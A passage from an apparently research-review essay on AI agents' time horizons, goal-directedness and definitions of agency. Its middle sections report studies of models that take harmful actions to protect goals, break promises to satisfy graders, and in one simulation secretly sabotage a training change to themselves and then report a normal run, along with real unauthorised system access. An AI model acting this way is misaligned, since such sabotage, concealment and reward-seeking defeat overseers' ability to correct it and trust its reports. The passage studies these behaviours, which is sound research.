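The table compares this formula with a logistic curve whose slope β is 0.6, for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Human time of the task | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

For tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, the two predictions are close. Ord's formula puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord used a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes his formula predicts. But for tasks several times as long as the 50% horizon, the predictions are far apart, and a user deciding whether to try an eight-hour task would draw quite different conclusions from them.

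METR's fitted curves are flatter than a constant failure rate implies. At the 50% point, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.96 per doubling of task length under Ord's formula, but by only about 0.7 according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons. This is not a clean test, because METR read both horizons off a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both logistic and constant-failure-rate curves to results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The two kinds of curve gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude, so this kind of data may not be enough to choose between them.

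Repeated runs of the same task suggest that the time a human needs doesn't fully determine a model's chance of success. If Ord's formula applied to every task separately, GPT-5 would have a 40–63% chance of success on each task that takes a human between 90 minutes and three hours. Six runs would then all succeed or all fail on only about 3–7% of these tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models and tasks. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time determined the chance of success.

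Most failures, then, seem to depend on whether a task suits the model rather than on bad luck that could strike at any minute. How long the task takes a human doesn't capture what makes it suitable. A constant failure rate may still approximate the average over many tasks, but it poorly describes what happens within one. Ord's later view, that the rate falls as a task goes on, is also hard to test with METR's data. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the test must assume that the opening part of a long task resembles a short task. That may not be true, since the first half-hour of an eight-hour project may go into reading and planning, while a half-hour task may start with the repair itself.

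### The same models in an office

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. Epoch AI tested models without these advantages by giving them its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to gather the context itself, and the graders hold its work to the standard they expect of a colleague. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks.

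Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% of the marks. An Epoch researcher had tried something similar in February, and the model failed every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested these newer versions and four other models. The two newer versions lead Epoch's general capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard for employees.

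GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of METR's week-long software tasks and still produce work that Epoch wouldn't accept from its staff. These results are compatible because a 65% score reflects partial credit, and a report that is two-thirds right may need so much correction that its editor would rather start again. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample. In METR's own follow-up work, agents had also done substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

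Internal figures that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, also show that its models did worse on tasks set by its staff than their benchmark results would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue against METR's chart. Naam estimated that METR's 80% horizon for the best model of September 1 would be 26.7 hours, and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared each company's internal horizon with an estimate for the same company's model, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

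The gap is known less precisely than these ratios suggest. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks and has no units of time; METR didn't measure them. Requiring 80% success also makes the internal figures very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees set are impossible or too vague. To reach 80% overall, a model must then complete 94% of the others, because 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94. With a slope of 0.6, that puts the 80% horizon at about a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon for feasible tasks, instead of a fifth, so the impossible tasks alone would shrink the internal horizon by a factor of five. If they made up more than 20% of tasks, there would be no 80% horizon.

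Familiarity with the work could account for much of the rest. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the same ratio would apply here if the companies counted the time their own experienced staff would need. Multiplying that by the factor of five for impossible tasks gives 25 to 90, a range that includes both 33 and 41. Even if this explanation is right, a manager who wants work done reliably inside a company should expect success on far shorter tasks than the headline horizon suggests.

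METR itself, in its answers to common questions, rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. It notes that most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that none of its tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a person. So there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who works on a project for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works entirely alone.

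Naam also objects that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This objection is harder to answer. Unfamiliar code and impossible tasks could explain why real work has shorter horizons, but if their effect stayed constant, the horizons would still double at the same rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues checked whether models improve more slowly on messier tasks. They rated METR's longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. On SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was even shorter than seven months.

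All of those tasks were still software problems with automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that progress might be slower on the full range of a software engineer's work. Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, and employees may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved. A company could separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks by running each new model on a fixed set of its employees' real tasks.

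## Do models pursue goals?

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully pursue the goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. By their measure, a weak model that uses all its ability is fully goal-directed, and so scores higher than a highly capable one that stops early.

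### Ability and its use

Their score compares three results on the same task:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average from choosing at random, and R* is the average the model would reach if it made full use of its measured abilities.

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the best pairs average 17.5 cm. The model measures blocks imperfectly, so its towers would average 17 cm if it fully used its ability. If they actually average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Its towers are on average 1 cm shorter than the best ones, 0.5 cm because its ability is limited and 0.5 cm because it didn't fully use that ability.

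Everitt and colleagues estimate R*, the hard number to obtain, by testing the parts of a task separately. Their models work in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks, with commands such as "measure a" and "stack a on b". Each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and the team explains in the prompt that repeated measurements help. The team first asks a model only to estimate the height of one block, and records its errors. A simulation then adds errors from this record to the true heights in the tower task, picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights and records their true heights. R* is the average over 10,000 rounds.

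In a second task, the model is given the heights and must work out how to make two towers as equal as possible, so it doesn't need to measure anything. In a third, it must also build the towers while some of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The fourth combines all of this with measuring.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, at least 1.3 cm too high,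 since no block was taller than 10 cm.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and somewhat worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it was capable of.

A low score could have other causes. A model may plan badly because it doesn't see how the parts of a task fit together, although judging by the team's logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. Developers may also have trained models to finish quickly, in which case a model that takes few measurements is pursuing a different goal quite well. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly argues that later agents learn little about their surroundings because developers optimise them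 to complete tasks in few steps.

### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. Later studies cover such models, but none uses quite the same measure.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put solutions to the tasks where agents could easily find them. On Terminal-Bench, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. The agents saw it in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a test of everyday digital chores, the help text described a command that returns the complete solution to the task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

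Caution doesn't explain the result. The team had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. Yet when the team put the solution in the prompt, the agents worked it into their plans and completed far more tasks. They could use the information but failed to notice that it mattered. This counts as unused ability only if noticing isn't itself one of the abilities a task requires. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs.

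In Deb and Krishnan (2026), *STOCKTAKE*, a model manages purchasing for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. It can't see problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier directly, only symptoms such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it must write down what it thinks is happening before it places an order. The skill score is 0 for a simple ordering rule that ignores the symptoms and 1 for a statistical program that receives the same observations as the model. (The program also knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation, which the model doesn't.)

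| Model | Hidden problems the model noticed | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than the rule that ignores symptoms. In one run, Claude recognised that the port was congested but later stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck in the same congestion, and the run ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek ordered too much. During a two-week canal closure, it ordered 80 units, about four weeks' demand, when 117 were already in transit, and paid extra for air freight.

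DeepSeek's heavy spending hardly looks like a lack of effort. A model can try hard to reach a goal and still do badly, and the skill score doesn't separate this from weak effort because its upper limit is the program's ability, not the model's. To apply Everitt and colleagues' formula here, researchers would also have to test how well each model orders when it is told exactly what is wrong.

### A map inside the model

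*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both what a model does and what happens inside it. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid, so a standard search algorithm could find the best moves from any position.

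The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 cells wide and 78.7% on grids 15 cells wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

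The team looked for an internal map by training a probe, a small network that receives some of the model's internal activity and predicts what is in each cell of the grid. The probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. The team also used a probe to look for plans. Given activity from just after the model's reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

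Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of them were, which they interpret as failures of perception rather than of goal-directedness. But even a map with the goal in a random place would make nearly half of all moves look right, because about two of the four directions on an open grid lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (86.9% compared with 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), so if the model was following an internal map, the probe decoded it poorly.

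Decoding can show that the model contains information about the goal's position, which is unsurprising because the position is in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose its moves, or that it treats the square as anything more than a labelled cell. A useful control would be to give the model the same grid with a different task, such as counting the walls. If the probe found the goal square just as easily, it would be detecting the label rather than an aim.

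The evidence would be stronger if changing the model's internal map changed its moves to match. The team tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The moves changed only when the team replaced the activity in every layer at once. Doing that for the part of the input that describes the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so the experiment doesn't isolate an internal goal that drives behaviour.

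### Steps nobody asked for

A system that pursues a goal may take steps that aren't in its instructions, including harmful ones, when something threatens the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this behavior in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, creating 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm to protect its goal or refuse and lose the goal.

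For 94 of these conflicts, the researchers built simulated mailboxes in which the model reads messages and acts through tools. They ran each version 1,880 times.

| What the model has to find out | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the messages are open, and the prompt says that only the harmful action will protect the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action protects the goal: the messages are open, but the prompt doesn't say what to do | 25.4% |
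| The facts as well: the model must find and open the messages itself | 2.8% |

The 2.8% is less reassuring than it looks because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. Among the runs that reached a decision, roughly one in six ended in harm. The unresolved runs are ambiguous in the same way as a poor tower in Blocksworld, since the model may have been unable to piece the facts together or may have stopped looking. A more capable model would reach a decision in more runs, and its harmful rate could be much higher or lower. The classification is also approximate, since a language model did it and one of the researchers agreed with 25 of the 30 labels they checked.

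The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was worse. Jaipersaud and Creager had it compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, then used those comparisons to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. The scores explained 56% of the variation in its choices on conflicts held out from the analysis.

But its choices also depended on details that should matter little to a system committed to a goal. When a single prompt supplied all the facts, the model chose harm in 47.8% of responses if it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% if it wrote a tool call. In another experiment, the model answered A or B before acting, and the researchers sometimes wrote that answer for it. It then took the harmful action about 98% of the time if they had written the harmful answer and about 3% of the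 time if they had written a refusal, almost regardless of which answer it would have preferred. The model seems to have acted consistently with whatever decision was already in its transcript.

Newer models also take unrequested steps, sometimes against their assigned task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI company that was about to change a model in a way that might stop the model from reporting on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the company's research agent, had objected to the change. In one run it secretly replaced the data for the change with zeros, so the change had no effect, and then reported a normal run. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The other eleven models each interfered in between 2 and 13 of 20 runs, but only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, and only once.

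These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the team searched for scenarios that would produce failures. The script also supplied much of the motive, since Gemini's earlier objections were in the simulated company's messages before the run began, and the model found them there. Outside simulations, Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. The harm in those cases was real, but the incidents aren't enough to establish what the models were pursuing.

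### What the grader wants

A model can do well in reinforcement learning by learning to do what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, an outside observer cannot tell which of these the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believe about their graders.

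The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in program code, for example, and users prefer double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks:

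gap = rate when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The parties' preferences need to be opposed because in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed the others shared it. The team taught the preferences through training instead of stating them in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise them as a test. The training documents described only what each party rewards, not how AI models behave, so that the model had no behaviour to copy.

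The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In conflicts over coding style between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between two of the others instead, the models' leaning towards one side changed much less during training.

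The same happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
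|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that its responses usually earn credit when the tests pass, and it made a promise that it then broke.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one point of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

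The trend comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 that never went through safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. The team had to rework the documents extensively before the method gave reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean that the documents hadn't worked. The gap also doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

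### Goal, score or story

The models in these studies may have been pursuing the goals they were given, pursuing a high score, or imitating what an agent in such a story would do.

The idea that models pursue their assigned goals fits the grid-world model's success with the locked door, but not its attraction to the useless key. It also fits the way Qwen weighed goals against harms. It fits the late version of o3 badly, because if that model had been trying to finish its coding task as an end in itself, a new belief about the grader should not have cut its broken promises from 87% to 9%. Gemini's sabotage went directly against its assignment, so any goal it served was not the one the company had set.

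Højmark and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence for any of these explanations, and it supports the one that models pursue a high score. It doesn't show that models in general look for the easiest way to get one. Before Redwood's training, gpt-oss-120b already tended towards the grader's preferred style, yet in AppWorld it ignored a command that would have given it the complete solution. A model can adapt to what it has learned about a grader without searching for new ways to raise its score.

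According to The Jerusalem Post, the model's maker, Anthropic, supports the imitation explanation. The company argues that AIs in science fiction often rebel when someone tries to switch them off, and that models trained on such stories may repeat the pattern. Imitation would explain why Qwen stuck to choices that researchers had written for it, and why Gemini acted on objections it found in a script. It doesn't explain the o3 result, because both copies faced the same situation and had read about the same parties, and only the preferences were swapped.

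In Anthropic's earlier simulations, from 2025, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. We would expect the opposite from a model knowingly playing along with a fiction. But a model could call the situation real as part of the fiction, and a model trying to get a good score would also behave better when it suspected a test.

A better test would make the three explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a hospital's deliveries on time. It learns from company emails that a new system is about to take over some of the work, and it has the means to block the change. Researchers could vary three facts independently and count how often the agent blocks the change.

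| What the researchers vary | If it pursues the assigned goal | If it pursues a high score | If it imitates stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emails show that the new system delivers more reliably, or less | It blocks only the less reliable system | Little change | Little change |
| Training documents say that the grader rewards blocking, or penalises it | Little change | It follows the grader | Little change |
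| The new system replaces the agent itself, or an ordinary scheduling program | Little change | Little change | It blocks mainly its own replacement |

The three variations give eight combinations, so the experiment could also measure a mixture of motives. The last row has a weakness, because a model with a goal of its own survival would also resist mainly its own replacement. Researchers could reduce this problem by using forms of replacement that are rare in fiction, such as gradually transferring the agent's duties to several small programs. They would also have to check beforehand that the model can find and understand the emails. In Jaipersaud and Creager's hardest version, most runs never reached a decision, and in this experiment such runs would look like indifference to the goal, the score and the story.

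## Is this genuine agency?

Even if researchers knew exactly what a model pursues when it works on a computer, they could still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they define the word differently. Some definitions include thermostats, while others exclude every machine built so far.

Suppose a model has a shell, and a user asks it to repair a small program that calculates average rainfall. For monthly figures of 10, 20 and 30 millimetres, the program should return 20, but it returns 30 because it divides the total by one less than the number of months. The model runs the program's two tests, and one fails. It opens the file, changes the divisor to the number of months and runs the tests again. Now the other test, which checks that an empty list returns 0, fails because the program divides by zero and stops with an error. The old version passed this test by accident, because it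 divided 0 by −1. The model adds a line to handle empty lists, both tests pass, and it reports that the repair is done.

Without the shell, the user pastes the code and the error into a chat, and the model replies with a corrected version. The reply may be just as good, but if the model has overlooked the empty list, it gets no feedback showing the mistake.

### Sensing and acting

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat fits this definition, and so does the model in both versions of the repair, if the prompt counts as what the chat model perceives and its reply as its action.

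Franklin and Graesser gave a stricter definition in a 1996 paper on the difference between agents and ordinary programs. An agent must sense and act over time, follow its own agenda and affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and its output doesn't normally change its later input, but a thermostat still qualifies. The shell matters under this definition because it lets the model's actions affect its later input, while a single chat reply has no such effect. For example, the model's first edit caused the second test to fail, and the model then received that failure as input.

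We learn little about language models from a definition of "agent" that also includes thermostats. Russell and Norvig accept this because they offer the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, sets a stricter standard: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A thermostat follows a rule someone wrote in advance, whereas a model with tools can take a goal stated in ordinary language and work out steps that nobody wrote down, such as the two edits in the repair. Foster also expects agents to persist for a long time and to decide when to act. The repair run meets neither expectation well, since it starts on request and ends within minutes.

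One could object that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function, so its rule also existed in advance. Foster concedes this but says the difference is in what the designers had to specify. A thermostat's designer had to plan for cold rooms, but nobody had to plan for a rainfall program that fails on empty lists.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance on how the system is meant to work. The intentional stance involves treating the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system has goals if treating it as having them helps us predict and understand its behaviour.

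*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) counts a system as having the simplest kind of goal if assuming that goal helps us predict what the system does. For example, we can often predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to capture the queen, but saying that a pocket calculator wants correct answers adds nothing to what we already know about it.

In the repair, an observer who assumes that the model wants the tests to pass can predict that it will run them after each edit and keep working after a failure. Nobody could predict this in practice by working through the billions of multiplications behind each token. Observers can also test which supposed goal fits the model's behavior better. A model that wants passing tests would edit the test file when that is easier than repairing the program, while one that wants a working program would leave the tests alone. In the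 chat version there is less to predict, because the model responds only once.

The usual objection is that anything can be described in this way. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem appears in the mathematics, because if a reward function gives zero for every outcome, anything a system does is optimal. Under the definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, a 2022 paper on formal definitions of agency, even a machine with no outputs can count as acting, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

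Dennett's criterion can rule out goals in the rock, because a goal that fits every possible behaviour doesn't help predict what the rock will do, and physics predicts it just as well without any desires. A harder question is whether the model would stop having goals if someone could predict its behaviour by calculating its whole network. Dung thinks it would still have them, because goals of this kind consist of objective patterns in behaviour. The trajectory contains the sequence of edit, test and new edit whether or not an observer finds that pattern useful.

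### If actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that producing a good result isn't enough to make something an agent. It proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently and it was aware of the change. Its example is a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

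Their simplest case is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese, so it should go right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, that chance falls to 30% and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if q stays at 0.9 but p drops to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. A mouse that learns to switch in both cases is adapting to the effects of its choices. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for working out which variables in a system are decisions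 and which are the goals behind them.

An experimenter could test the repair run in a similar way by telling the model that a script copies the rainfall program from a template before each test, so edits to the program itself have no effect. If the model edits the template instead, it has adapted, unlike a fixed script that always edits the same file.

A shell makes this experiment convenient, but the criterion doesn't require one. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), GPT-4 was asked to get a user to say "banana" and was told in the prompt that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". In the chat version of the repair, the model could likewise write different code if it learned that the user has an old version of Python.

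It is less clear what passes the test. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has fixed its parameters, because it no longer adapts, but that the policy and its training process together are. Similarly, they say a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if it controlled a device that cools. A language model's parameters are also fixed during the repair. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when someone explains that the consequences have changed, and a language model can respond to such explanations too. The most natural reading is that the run passes the test but the stored parameters don't.

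In practice, telling a model about new effects might change its goal as well as its beliefs, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* acknowledges that slightly different prompts may do this. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the wording, letting the model discover the new effects by trial and error or, as Højmark and colleagues did, changing its beliefs through training.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires that an agent be able to model internally what would happen if it acted in various ways. A model might edit the template because its training text contained many similar cases, without representing what would have happened otherwise. It would then pass the test of Kenton and colleagues but fail this one. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model represents these alternatives. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map and some multi-step plans from a grid-world model, but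 a plan for one route doesn't show that the model represents where the other routes would lead.

### A history of learning

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. The image classifier AlexNet learned from feedback, but its label for one picture has no effect on the next picture, so it couldn't learn to choose labels for their consequences. A robot whose programmer built in its route through a maze takes each step for the sake of a later one, but it hasn't learned to do so. A program that learned to play Atari games through reinforcement learning does qualify, because it learned to choose its moves for their later effects.

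That program estimated the total future reward Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After every action it corrected the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a program-repairing system learns in this way and values running the tests first at 0.2. Running them earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation whose best action it values at 0.8. With γ = 1, the correction is 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system comes to value running the tests for what follows from it.

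Language models usually learn from a score for the whole attempt, as in the training with hidden documents described earlier. Butlin accepts this kind of learning too, because an action's later effects still determine whether training reinforces it. A model that learned to repair programs this way therefore qualifies as an agent, and it remains one after training ends.

Under this account, adding or removing the shell at the time of the repair doesn't change whether the model is an agent. PaLM-540B used tools in the ReAct experiments after seeing a few examples, but it wasn't an agent in Butlin's sense because its pretraining had taught it only to predict text that its own outputs never affected. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason in text arguably is an agent, even if it never had a shell, because each token it writes becomes part of its later input and the reward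 depends on the result of the whole sequence.

Suppose a company records an agent's runs and trains a second model to imitate them. The two models might make the same repair, but on Butlin's account only the first would be an agent. This seems wrong if we want to use the concept of agency to predict what a system will do next.

Butlin answers that a history of learning gives a system standards that it can meet or fail, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Success at repairs shaped the first model, while similarity to recorded text shaped the second. This is a coherent reason for using the word this way, though it doesn't show that the models will behave differently. If they do, for example when a repair goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, the difference in their histories also matters in practice.

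### Agency in several dimensions

Dung argues that no single requirement is enough for agency and describes it along five dimensions. The table applies them to the two versions of the repair.

| Dimension | What it involves | Chat reply | Run with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbances | Slight | Clearer, since the run recovers from a failed test |
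| Autonomy | Acting without someone's intervention, and learning about the world | Low | Low at the start, higher once the loop is running |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world directly | None, since the user must apply the correction | Low, since the run changes files but not the physical world |
| Planning | Having learned to value steps for what they make possible | Depends on training | Depends on training |
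| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the shell gives the model more agency, even if it leaves planning and intentionality unchanged. In many other comparisons, neither system has more agency overall. A cat has more autonomy than the model in the repair run and acts on the physical world, but the model might be better at long-term planning.

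Dung's profile still allows a plain answer in one case, since a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. The text-only model already meets this minimum, because treating it as having the goal of predicting text accurately helps to predict what it does. Dung defends the five dimensions as useful for comparing animals and machines, so a different purpose could justify a different list.

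Intentionality is the hardest dimension to assess. A model can write that it changed the divisor because the test expected 20, then revise this explanation when someone objects. But Szeider's runs showed that a model's account of itself proves little. Van Duijn and colleagues also note that there is little evidence so far about how memory, tools and action bear on such questions.

### Something to lose

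A bacterium that swims towards sugar is helping itself survive. Because its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, some chemicals are good for it and others are bad. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses this example to explain three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, its goals or norms must arise from that process, and it must be the main source of its interaction with its surroundings.

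They conclude that language models, including those with tools and memory, fail the first two conditions and meet the third only in part. In the repair, people and other software keep the model running. A programmer supplies the tests. The model tends to satisfy them because of training that others designed, and it loses nothing if they never pass.

The shell helps a model meet the third condition. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act. By writing text that it will later read, a model can partly direct its own behavior instead of only reacting to the user's prompt. The edited file works the same way, because it changes the result of the next test. But they hold that however much a model does this, it isn't an agent unless it also meets the other two conditions.

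They write that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them, but in the repair the test output alone is enough for the model to detect that its first correction broke something. They could answer that the test only reports a violation of someone else's standard, which would leave their main point intact.

The more basic objection is that the first two conditions seem irrelevant to repairing a program. Dung argues that a useful account shouldn't rule out artificial agents from the start. Barandiaran and Almendros do leave room for machines in principle, however, because they don't require a metabolism. They think a network of habits that sustains itself through action could also make something an agent.

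A program that earned money by repairing software, paid for its own server and shut down if the money ran out would have something to lose. It is less clear whether its norms would be its own, because a person would still have chosen the arrangement. Today's repair run has nothing like this at stake. People who reject Barandiaran and Almendros's account can accept that, because they deny that an agent needs to have anything at stake.

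### Acting without intelligence

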